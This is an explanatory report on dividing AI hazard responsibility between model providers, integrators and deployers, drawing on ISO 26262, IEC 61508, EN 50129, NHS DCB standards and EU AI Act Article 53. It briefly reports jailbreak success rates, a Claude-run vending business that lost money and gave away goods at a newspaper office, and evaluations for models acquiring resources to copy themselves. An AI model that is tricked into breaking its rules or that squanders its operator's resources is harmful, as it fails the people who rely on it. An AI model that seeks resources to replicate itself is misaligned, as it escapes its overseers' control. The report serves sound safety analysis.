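# Dividing responsibility for hazards between foundation model providers and the companies that build on their models

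## Hazards, registers and the companies involved

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks, such as answering customers' letters or summarising medical records. A small group of companies trains the leading models, and far more organisations build products on them. Most of these organisations send text to the maker's servers and receive the model's reply, while some download the model and run it themselves. When such a product harms someone, the cause may be the model, the software around it or the way an organisation used the product. Several companies could have prevented the harm, and each may have assumed that another would.

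Safety engineers already have terms for dividing responsibility, and the basic ones apply to AI with little change. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) date safety engineering to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military technology.

### One hazard and its log entry

Suppose a hospital uses an application to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward. The application sends the patient's record to a foundation model, receives a draft and shows it to a hospital doctor, who reads and signs it. One draft omits a patient's penicillin allergy.

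The omission is a *hazard*, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. Another example, from McDermid and colleagues, is a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. The omission may never cause harm, since the family doctor may know the patient well or have no reason to prescribe penicillin. But Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, warns that an allergy missing from the record can put a patient at immediate risk, and that mistakes in medical records easily spread into referral letters and later notes.

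A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about, and one hazard usually has several. The model may omit the allergy when it condenses a long record, the application may cut off the record's last pages before sending it, or the hospital doctor may sign the draft without reading it. A *control* is a measure that makes the hazard less frequent or the harm less severe. The software company could have the application copy the allergy list directly from the record into the letter, so that the model never handles it. This control fails if a nurse types an allergy into the free-text notes and leaves the list empty. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the controls are applied. "Risk" here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, as in Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

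A *hazard log*, or risk register, is the running record of all this. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a British specification for exchanging health data between computer systems, is a real one. Its keepers add new hazards, controls and evidence as they go, and track the status of each action. They rate hazards from 1 to 5 by combining five grades of likelihood with five grades of consequence. The death of one patient counts as a major consequence and the death of several as catastrophic. On that scale, an invented entry for the letter-drafting application might look like this:

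| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft discharge letter omits an allergy that appears in the patient's record |
| Possible harm | The family doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient has a severe or fatal reaction |
| Causes | The model drops the allergy while condensing a long record; the application cuts the record short; the hospital doctor signs without comparing letter and record |
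| Rating before controls | Likelihood medium, consequence major: 3 |
| Controls | The application copies the allergy list into the letter without using the model (software company); the doctor checks allergies before signing (hospital) |
| Rating after controls | Likelihood low, consequence major: 3 |
| Evidence | The software company's test on past letters; the hospital's monthly audit of signed letters |
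| Status | Controls in place; next review in three months |
| Owner | The hospital |

These controls make the omission rarer, but the rating stays at 3 because the UK Core scale gives a major consequence a 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low. A 3 means an undesirable level of risk, acceptable only when reducing it further is impractical. The *hazard owner* has to judge whether the hospital has reached that point and whether it should keep using the application. This is the named party that must make sure the hazard is under control and must accept or refuse the residual risk. If the last field, which names the owner, were blank, nobody would have a duty to act on the hazard.

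### Owning a hazard, carrying out a control and being liable

In the example, the software company writes the code that copies the allergy list, and the doctor checks each draft. Both carry out controls, but the hospital owns the hazard. If the software company removes the copying step in an update, the hospital has to notice and either ask for a replacement or stop using the application. Another hospital might reasonably have insisted that the software company own the hazard. There are rules for deciding this, and they matter more as the chain of companies gets longer.

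Legal liability is also a separate question. It concerns who must pay compensation or a penalty after harm, and a court may settle it years later under the law and contracts in force. The court might hold the software company liable for a defective product even though the hospital owned the hazard. A supplier can also promise in a contract to pay for damage without accepting any duty to look for its causes. Such a clause lets the hospital sue the supplier, but it doesn't restore the allergy missing from the letter.

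Owning a hazard is only useful if the owner has some power over the controls or over the decision to use the product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU Act, cites American experience with ordinary software, where makers in some settings shifted risk management onto their users. This can weaken safety when the people responsible lack practical control.

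### The chain of companies

The hospital example involves a chain of four parties. The *model provider* trains the foundation model and makes it available. The *integrator*, here the software company, builds an application on it. The *deployer*, here the hospital, uses the application under its own authority. The *affected person*, here the patient, has usually chosen none of the other three and may not know that a model was involved in producing the letter.

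Real supply chains are often longer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, compiled a large dataset of relationships between AI organisations from public documents. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model, so a client's customer is at least three steps from the company that trained it. In another, ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service.

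The EU AI Act divides the companies into three legal roles. The first is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications. The second is the provider of an AI system, which develops an application, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The third is the deployer, which uses that system under its own authority. A model becomes a system when other components are added, such as an interface through which people can use it.

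People blur the last two roles when they say that a company "deploys" a model by launching a product. Cen and colleagues themselves list "chatbot deployer" among OpenAI's roles. In the Act's terms, OpenAI is the *provider* of its chatbot, and a bank whose staff use the chatbot at work is the deployer. The difference matters because the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for use in the courts or in school admissions, to manage risks continuously. A software company that mistook itself for a deployer could overlook that duty. "Integrator" is the safer word for the company that builds the application, and "downstream company" can be used where the distinction between integrator and deployer doesn't matter.

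A company's role depends on what it does, so one company can hold several roles. If the hospital's own programmers build the letter application, the hospital is both integrator and deployer. If a model provider builds the application and runs it for its own staff, it holds all three roles. Roles can also change. Under Article 25 of the Act, any deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

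A *handover* takes place when one party passes a hazard to another, with the evidence and the residual risk, and the other knowingly accepts it. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which wrote a British standard for clinical referrals, attempted something like this with hazards it could not remove itself. According to its *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, the standard reduces some risks, and the PRSB transferred others, with guidance, to the organisations that would put the standard into practice. It added that this guidance should become a requirement, which is sensible because a supplier can write "transferred" in its own report without the recipient having agreed. A company that holds all the roles doesn't need a handover to another company, though its departments can still lose track of a hazard passed between them.

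### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the use

Responsibility for hazards is hard to divide mainly because the company that knows most about a foundation model's hazards usually cannot see where they would do harm. The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and where the model tends to fail. It does not know that a particular hospital is feeding in forty-page records with the allergies on page 38. The hospital and its software company know that, but they cannot examine the training data, and they see only the test results that the provider chooses or is required to share.

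McDermid and colleagues call these two bodies of work "upstream" and "downstream" safety. Upstream work measures what a model can do, largely without reference to any application. Downstream work, the older tradition, examines a product where it is used. Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs a different hazard log in a care home than in a factory. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit its force. In a factory, maintenance workers are most at risk, and the best control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

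A provider's test results are hard to interpret for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, can succeed in tens of percent of tests, whereas safety engineers in other fields may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer. They argue, however, that nobody can tell whether a jailbreak success rate is acceptable without knowing the application. The acceptable rate would be lower for a chatbot that gives medication advice than for one that books restaurants.

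Even a provider that builds the application itself can be surprised by a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The first version lost money, but a later one, with better models and oversight tools, did much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This is a single case with trivial stakes, but Anthropic had full knowledge of the model and had already run the application, and still did not foresee what a different group of people would do with it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is used with particular tools in a particular setting, and that risk management has to continue during deployment.

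Some responsibility should stay with the model provider, because some hazards are far easier to control in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive passages from its training data, where one fix by the provider does more than hundreds of integrators each building their own filter. Downstream companies also depend on the provider for information, and Article 53 of the Act obliges model providers to supply some of it.

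Information from the provider may not be enough, because someone has to work out which hazards it implies for a particular product. A provider might report that its model performs poorly in conditions unlike those in its training data. McDermid and colleagues consider what this would mean for a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany. Someone would need to check whether the two countries have different road signs, and whether matching signs mean the same thing and are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance. The provider has no reason to check this, and the carmaker may not know that it should. McDermid and colleagues say that turning general weaknesses into specific hazards is still a research problem.

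An integrator can narrow the gap by testing. The software company can run a thousand old records through the model and count the allergies it leaves out. This gives the company a failure rate for that version of the model on those records, but it would also need to know why the failures happened to predict when they will happen again.

Engineers' habits widen the gap in responsibility. Cen and colleagues cite interviews by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that people building AI from ready-made components tend to take responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Nobody then takes responsibility for a hazard that arises from how two components interact, such as when a model skims a long record.

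### How many organisations rest on how few providers

The chain is also lopsided. Starting from 36 large model providers, Cen and colleagues searched the web for documents about their deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The search led from the 36 providers to about 9,700 organisations. To check the extraction, the researchers drew 50 relationships at random. They confirmed 45 in full, found an error in one and could not check the other four against their sources.

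Within this network 1,204 companies have established ties that concern AI models, and the best-connected tenth of them hold about 85% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. One takes each company's share of all relationships, squares it and adds up the squares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If *N* companies had equal shares, *H* would be 1/*N*, so 1/*H* is the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. For the model network, 1/*H* is 27.6, so the 1,204 companies are about as concentrated as 28 equal ones would be.

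Cen and colleagues counted the organisations within two steps downstream of each supplier, across supply relationships of every kind, including computing power as well as models. They found 852 for OpenAI, 924 for Anthropic and 1,019 for Google.

These figures count publicly documented relationships, mostly those described in English. They do not count applications, users or revenue, and the 9,700 organisations include investors and governments as well as integrators. Coverage is best around the 36 companies where the search began, so small firms that build on a model and never issue a press release are probably missing. Cen and colleagues think that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration. The figures don't show how many hospital applications depend on one model, but they make it likely that many different applications share a few suppliers.

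One flaw in a foundation model can be a cause in hundreds of hazard log entries at once. Safety engineers use the term *common cause failure* when a single problem makes several things fail together. If a new version of a model drops more details from long documents, every letter-drafting application that uses it gets worse in the same week, but each hospital sees only its own letters. Adding a second AI application to check the first may help less than expected. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models with the same training data will probably have similar limitations, and that two applications adapted from the same model may inherit the same weakness. The hospital may not know that both of its suppliers buy from the same provider.

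Only the foundation model provider can see patterns of failure across its customers, and only if they report failures to it. But because it has so many customers, it is also the party least able to discuss each hazard with each of them. In practice, it writes one set of documents for everyone and leaves each downstream company to work out which parts apply to its product.

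## How other safety-critical industries pass hazards from supplier to integrator

Makers of general-purpose parts had this problem long before foundation models. A company that makes computer chips for brakes, or pressure sensors for chemical plants, sells the same part to many customers and never sees most of their products. Standards in several industries now specify what such a supplier must document for its customers and what the customers must do with that information.

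The handover from supplier to integrator has to join two kinds of analysis, both of which McDermid and colleagues describe. *Failure modes and effects analysis* starts from the known ways a component fails and works up to the effect on the whole system. *Fault tree analysis* starts from a hazard and works down to the failures that could cause it, alone or in combination. A supplier can begin the upward analysis but can't finish it, because it doesn't know the system. An integrator can't extend the downward analysis into a bought component unless the supplier has explained how that component fails.

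### Parts for an unknown car

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers normally apply it to one function of one vehicle, such as electric steering. They list the hazards and rate each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The ratings run from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development.

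A chip maker has no vehicle to analyze, so ISO 26262 lets it develop a *safety element out of context*, a safety-related part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier assumes what job the part will do, which safety requirements a carmaker would give it, and what the rest of the car will provide. Each of these is an *assumption of use*, a condition that must hold in the finished product for the supplier's safety claim to be valid. A typical assumption for a chip is that a separate circuit will detect within a few milliseconds if the chip freezes, and will switch the function off.

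The supplier designs and tests the chip against a list of assumptions about the system it will be used in, then gives customers the list and the evidence. The customer's engineers compare each assumption with their own design. If the supplier assumed that a separate circuit would detect a frozen chip, and their brake unit has no such circuit, they may be able to show that this doesn't matter, perhaps because another part of the unit would detect the failure in time. Otherwise, they have to change the brake unit or get the supplier to change the chip. A customer that skips the comparison has no valid safety claim for the chip in its brakes, even though it has the same supplier certificate as every other customer.

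When a supplier develops a part for a known customer, ISO 26262 requires the two companies to make a *development interface agreement*. It divides the safety work between them, lists the documents they will exchange and names the people responsible on each side. A supplier developing a part out of context has no customer to make this agreement with yet, so its assumptions about how the part will be used have to serve much of the same purpose.

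### How a customer's maintenance changes the risk

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and plants that handle dangerous chemicals use it widely. If a supplier claims that a component meets the standard, the component is a *compliant item* and must come with a *safety manual*. The manual describes what the component does, how and how often it can fail, and the limits within which a customer may use it. For software, the manual also identifies the exact version and its known faults.

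Some of the entries are jobs for the customer. Take a sensor that should stop a pump when the pressure gets too high. It may break without anyone noticing, because in normal operation it has nothing to do. The manual therefore gives the rate of such hidden failures, and the customer has to test the sensor at regular intervals. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ per hour and the customer tests every *T* hours, the average probability that a single sensor will fail when needed is roughly

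$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The probability that a sensor is broken when it is needed is roughly its rate of hidden failures multiplied by the time between tests, divided by 2 because a sensor that breaks between two tests has, on average, been broken for half the interval. With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), this probability is about 0.4%. If the plant tests only every five years, it rises to about 2.2%. IEC 61508 groups safety functions into integrity levels by this probability, and the longer interval drops the sensor's function from level 2 to level 1. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the supplier can calculate the residual risk only by assuming how often the customer will test it.

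A customer may also use software that was not developed to IEC 61508, but someone then has to justify it, either from its record in use or by assessing how its developers built and tested it.

### A railway condition from start to finish

The railway equivalent of an assumption of use is a *safety-related application condition*, which must hold for the customer to install and operate the equipment safely. The European standard for signalling electronics is EN 50129. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, approved its newest edition, *Railway Application* (2026), in April 2026. National bodies have until May 2029 to withdraw standards that conflict with it, so the 2018 edition has not yet been fully replaced.

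Suppliers and railways argue for safety through *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Under EN 50129, a supplier can write a generic safety case for a product it sells to many railways. CENELEC wants countries to accept one another's approvals of generic products, but not of individual installations, each of which needs its own safety case. Application conditions connect the generic safety case to the one for each installation.

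In a hypothetical case, a supplier makes axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels into and out of a stretch of track. If the counts match, the track is clear. After a power cut the counter loses its count, and a technician has to reset it to zero. If a train is standing on the track at that moment, the counter will report the track as clear, and the signals may let a second train in.

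The supplier cannot remove this hazard, because its sensors are at the two ends of the track and can't detect a train standing between them. It therefore exports a condition in its safety case that nobody may reset the counter and return the track to normal use without first confirming by some other means that the track is empty. The supplier notes in its own hazard log that the hazard depends on this condition and leaves the entry open.

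The integrator, which is building the signalling for a new line, copies the condition into its log and assigns it to a named engineer, who has to decide whether it applies to this line and whether her company can meet it. Sending the document does not by itself relieve the supplier of responsibility for the hazard. The EU's common safety method for railway risk, Regulation 402/2013, covers significant changes to a railway and lets one company transfer a hazard to another only if the other agrees. The first company may mark the hazard as controlled only after the second has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

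Next, the engineer must prove that the integrator meets the condition. She has the signalling system hold the signal at red after every reset until one train has passed through slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. To test this, she parks a wagon on the track, resets the counter and checks that the signal stays red. But she cannot control how drivers behave. Under EN 50129, an integrator must either satisfy each condition it receives or carry it forward into the conditions of its own safety case, so she passes the rule about driving slowly to the railway operator.

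The operator adds the rule to its rulebook, trains its drivers and sends the engineer the new page and the training records. She attaches these and her test report to the log entry, and an independent assessor checks the file. She closes the entry only after this check, and the supplier can then record the hazard as controlled. If the operator drops the rule five years later, the hazard is open again, even if the logs still list it as controlled.

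CENELEC largely leaves open who should do each piece of this work, as long as the people in certain roles are independent of one another, so each project has to name the people who will do it. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, requires every chapter of a project's safety case to detail its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats, which makes it harder for an integrator to leave an inconvenient condition in an appendix.

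### Medical devices and the limits of disclosure

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Under European law, they must first reduce a risk through safe design, then add protection such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for what is left. They must also inform users of the residual risks.

Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, which runs the English health service, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that a manufacturer owns its risk files and has no obligation to show them to a hospital. The manufacturer only has to state the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling.

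A medical device manufacturer decides for every hospital that the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody at the hospital has to agree, so the risk is not fully handed over. A nurse can use a syringe pump for years without opening the manual. This arrangement is easier to defend for a pump, which does one job in much the same way in every hospital, than for software that each hospital connects to different records and uses differently.

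### Two standards and two hazard logs

England's standards for health software come closer to a real handover. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160, published as NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), applies to the hospital, surgery or care provider that deploys the software. Each side keeps its own hazard log and appoints its own *clinical safety officer*, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs the system off as safe to use.

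The manufacturer's clinical safety case report, which the deployer has a right to see, links the two. According to Shahidipour, the report describes the risks, the controls that the manufacturer has built in and any "transferred" controls, which the deployer has to carry out. The deployer assesses and implements these, and adds local hazards to those already identified, for example from staff training or a connection to another system.

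Some suppliers help deployers with their half of the work. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has the healthcare organisation declare that it has reviewed the company's documents and keeps a local hazard log with its own controls and assessment of residual risk. The template is useful to a small clinic with no safety engineer, but a clinic can also sign the supplier's statement of acceptance without having read the documents behind it.

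The current versions are DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The review calls them mandatory, but the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" these versions. Parliament has since changed the law so that new standards can require full compliance and bind IT providers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions, and it accepted consultation responses until 11 September 2026.

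### AI tools that draft clinical notes

An *ambient scribe* records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the two standards to these tools. The hospital has to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete its DCB0160 documents and make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129. It should ask how often the product makes errors and omissions, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Staff must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it.

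Device law covers only some of these tools. The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, published guidance on 29 July 2026 and wrote jointly to hospitals the same day in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Under the guidance, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Their makers have no duty under device law to disclose residual risks, so the DCB standards are the main remaining way to hand over information about hazards.

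Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out of the note. The two logs might treat this one hazard as follows (the entries are invented):

| | Scribe company's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Speech recognition misses the word; the model drops it from the summary | The clinic is noisy; the doctor approves the note unread |
| Own controls | Software searches the transcript for allergies and flags any that the note lacks | Training for doctors; better placing of microphones |
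| Transferred control | The doctor must compare the note with the flags | Accepted and added to the clinic's procedure |
| Evidence | Omission rate in recorded test consultations | Monthly audit of approved notes |
| Sign-off | The company's clinical safety officer | The hospital's clinical safety officer |

The table has no column for the company that trained the language model. The scribe company may well rent its model from a foundation model provider, but the standards place their duties on the manufacturer of the health IT system and the organisation that deploys it. A provider that sells general access to a model is neither, so it doesn't have to keep a hazard log for the scribe or appoint a clinical safety officer. The hospital has a right to the scribe company's safety case report, but the scribe company has no right to one from the model provider.

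NHS England has dealt with the underlying model mostly by advising hospitals. It warns in its guidance that externally hosted models bring risks because users have little control over how the models work and handle data. In the July letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell hospital boards to secure contractual rights to deal with emerging risks, including when the AI model changes. These rights are against the scribe company, which needs similar terms with its own supplier to honour them.

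In its consultation on the revision, NHS England asks whether the standards should also cover integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that can transfer across systems, and whether the guidance should extend to AI. None of the questions is specifically about foundation model providers.

### What a handover depends on

All of these schemes need the supplier to define the component. The sensor's failure rate applies to a particular model of sensor, and a software safety manual applies to one version. If a provider changes a foundation model but keeps its name, a customer's test results may describe a version that is no longer available.

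The supplier also has to state its assumptions in a form the customer can check. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a brake unit has a separate circuit to detect when the chip freezes. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" is much less useful, because no test would settle a disagreement between the supplier and the customer about whether the customer had followed it.

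The syringe pump's label does not require explicit acceptance. The railway engineer and the hospital's clinical safety officer, by contrast, each have to respond to the particular condition, and can find that their organisation is unable to meet it. Their names are on the entry, so a colleague who discovers a problem knows whom to call. A condition addressed to "the customer" can go unread in a large hospital, because the contract is with the purchasing department rather than the doctors who use the software.

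Customers also need a way to send a condition back to the supplier when they cannot meet it, as when a carmaker asks for a different chip, and to report failures they see. Otherwise the supplier won't learn which of its assumptions were wrong. If a scribe counts as a medical device, a hospital can report problems to the MHRA as well as the manufacturer, so the regulator can hear about them even if the manufacturer ignores them.

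In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups on the DCB standards with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers. Participants consistently judged the means of enforcing compliance to be insufficient, even though the health service had spent 15 years building up the system and had trained thousands of officers. A new scheme for foundation models would start with much less experience and far fewer trained officers.

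### A component with unlimited uses

McDermid and colleagues doubt that out-of-context analysis works well even for ordinary parts whose uses vary. One of them advised on a flat "pancake" motor for electric cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one per wheel. A supplier that doesn't know the car has to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues have found harder than analysing one actual design.

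The hazard from a sudden motor surge depends on the car's layout. If the motor drives one wheel, the car pulls to one side, but if it drives an axle, both wheels surge together and the car lunges forward. The supplier can't say how dangerous a surge is, or how quickly the car must cut the power, until it knows which car the motor will go into.

Still, a supplier can list all four layouts, whereas nobody can list every use of a foundation model. The bigger difficulty is that the use determines what counts as a failure. A chip that adds two numbers wrongly has failed in any car, but whether a model has failed by leaving out a detail depends on the task. The omission is a failure in a discharge letter and may be right in a one-line summary. The provider therefore can't publish a general omission rate the way a sensor maker publishes a failure rate. Car engineers have met a milder version of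 this problem, and now also assess the *safety of the intended function*, meaning whether a system is safe when nothing in it has broken. McDermid and colleagues regard this as the closest match in traditional safety engineering to the way AI companies evaluate their models' capabilities.

Those evaluations mostly address other dangers. In the version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that McDermid and colleagues examined, the company looked for models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, help people make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or speed up AI research. These dangers are serious, and the provider is the right party to deal with them. But McDermid and colleagues point out that they are neither hazards nor failure modes in the traditional sense. A scribe company could not use evaluations of these dangers to work out how often its notes will omit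 an allergy.

A provider could still use the car industry's method for selected uses. For one fixed version of its model, it could publish the omission rate in summaries of English medical records of up to 20 pages, and list the assumptions behind the figure, such as that the application sends the whole record. A hospital with 40-page records would then know that the figure doesn't cover them. The provider would make no claim about other uses. This would be a small version of a component safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that customers would benefit from component safety cases and that frontier AI developers do not currently make them available.

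Outside those selected uses, the integrator would have to do the analysis itself. It has an advantage over the motor supplier because it is working on an actual design. But McDermid and colleagues stress that traditional safety analysis requires being able to see the design, and an integrator that rents a model cannot look inside it. It could instead rely on the model's record in use, as IEC 61508 allows for older software. That would require a long period of use of one version under similar conditions, and the provider may withdraw the version before the integrator has gathered enough evidence.

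## What the EU AI Act requires model providers to pass on

A chip maker that follows ISO 26262 has to give its customers the assumptions behind its safety claims. The nearest equivalent for foundation models on the European market is a legal duty in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. This duty is far less specific, and how useful it is to an integrator filling in a hazard log depends mostly on how much the word "limitations" covers.

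Article 53(1)(b) of the Act, as consolidated in July 2026 and reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a model provider to write documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their AI systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. These duties are subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets.

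Providers owe this duty only to integrators, so a hospital that buys a finished letter-drafting application has to rely on whatever its software company passes on. Providers of some openly licensed models are exempt. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 53 unchanged.

### Annex XII and the allergy entry

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* has eleven items. Suppose the software company is filling in the log entry for a discharge letter that omits an allergy, and the model provider has supplied every item in full.

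| Annex XII item | What it adds to the entry |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system that can use the model | A warning, if medical records fall outside the intended tasks |
| Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider permits medical use, and on what conditions |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Nothing about the hazard |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Possible causes, for example in the way the model searches a patient database |
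| Versions of relevant software | A detail to record beside any test results |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Nothing the company can use |
| Types and format of input and output | A possible cause, if the model can't read scanned pages |
| Licence | Nothing about the hazard |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | Possible controls, if the instructions cover long documents |
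| Maximum size of input and output | A cause: the application may have to cut off a record that exceeds the limit |
| Type, origin and preparation of the training, testing and validation data | At most a hint that the model has seen few medical records |

The maximum input size is the most useful item because the company had already listed a shortened record as a possible cause. The company can now compare the hospital's longest records with that limit and either rule out this cause or split long records into parts.

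The model can also drop the allergy when it condenses a record that fits within the limit. Annex XII has no item covering this failure and doesn't require the provider to state how likely it is, so the company can't rate the hazard before or after its controls. The annex also doesn't require a list of known faults, which IEC 61508 requires in a software safety manual.

### Evaluation results go to the authorities

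Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to keep a separate file for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises foundation models. The file must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include "the results of its evaluation". The provider hands it over only on request. The paragraph about integrators doesn't mention evaluation results.

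Annex XI sets the minimum content of this file. Its first section applies to every provider and covers topics such as design, data, computing power and energy use. Its second section applies only to models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must describe in detail their evaluation methods and results, including how they identify limitations, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

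Most large providers meet these duties through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the requirements of both annexes and marks who should receive each answer. Integrators should get their part without asking, while authorities have to request specific items and give a legal basis, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Oliver and Bommasani, the chapter's chair and vice-chair.

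| Information | Integrators | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | AI Office only |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes |
| Subject areas, regions and languages of the data | No | Yes |
| Measures to find biases in the data | No | Yes |
| Training method, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for | No | Yes |
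| Results of evaluations | No field | No field |

Some of the answers reserved for authorities would help the software company. If the training data contained very little clinical text in Dutch, a company selling to Dutch hospitals should do more testing with Dutch letters. The form gives the company only broad categories of origin for the data, such as "web crawling" or "user data", and a general description of how the provider processed it. Even for intended uses, a provider may either describe the uses it has in mind or list those it restricts.

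Article 53 explicitly mentions evaluation results, but the form has no field for them, even in the information meant for the authorities. It also has no field for known limitations. Providers of systemic-risk models document their evaluations under the Code's separate safety chapter. A provider of a smaller model could complete the form without reporting any test scores. That would not necessarily satisfy the law, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

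When one company makes a model and an integrator builds a high-risk system on it, the AI Office may request the model's documentation to check whether the system complies. The authorities could therefore judge the integrator's product using facts about the model that the integrator has never seen.

### How much "limitations" covers

The annex is only a minimum. Providers also have a general duty to give integrators a good understanding of the model's limitations. An integrator that doesn't know that the model tends to lose details in long documents arguably lacks that understanding, even if it has all eleven items in the annex.

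*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) reads the Act generously, concluding that it ensures integrators receive what they need for their own risk management. The paper compares the required documentation to model cards, which report a model's performance, known risks and failure modes. But it also quotes Article 53 as requiring providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", a phrase that is in Annex IV, which lists what the maker of a high-risk *system* must document, and not in Article 53. The integrator would have to document those outcomes, and the paper's reading assumes that the integrator has already learned enough from the provider to do so.

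A provider's lawyer could argue that legislators named evaluation results in the paragraph on authorities but left them out of the next one, on integrators. The July 2026 amendments strengthen this argument because they add a duty to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" in Article 25, which covers other situations, but not in Article 53. The provider could also treat its test results as confidential business information.

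The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general word can cover a specific case. Article 25 itself uses the new phrase to illustrate a broader duty to provide "necessary information". If a provider's own tests show that a model loses details in long documents and the provider doesn't tell integrators, it has hardly given them a good understanding of the model's limitations. The generous reading is therefore persuasive for weaknesses the provider knows about.

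The argument is much less persuasive for numbers. "The model may omit details from long documents" is a true statement of a limitation, and the software company could use it to add a cause to its log, but not to rate how likely omissions are. The article also doesn't clearly oblige a provider to measure something it has never measured, such as the omission rate in discharge letters, so the company would have to run that test itself.

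### Asking the provider

Companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter must publish a contact point and, on request, supply additional information that an integrator needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product. The information is due within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request, except in exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets remain protected.

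This is the integrator's best way to get a likelihood for its log, if it asks a precise question. The software company might write: "For the version we use, have you measured how often summaries of 20- to 40-page English documents omit a fact the model was told to keep? If so, what were the results?" A signatory that has the figure would need a good reason to withhold it. If the company instead asks whether the model is safe for healthcare, it will probably get a link to the usage policy. A small firm without a safety engineer may not know what to ask, and the Code does not require the provider to run a new test for the firm.

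OpenAI and Google both have contact points for requesting model documentation under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form also takes copyright complaints. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* has visitors choose whether they are writing as an authority or as an integrator.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025 because it thought the Code restricted innovation (Euronews, 2025), and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

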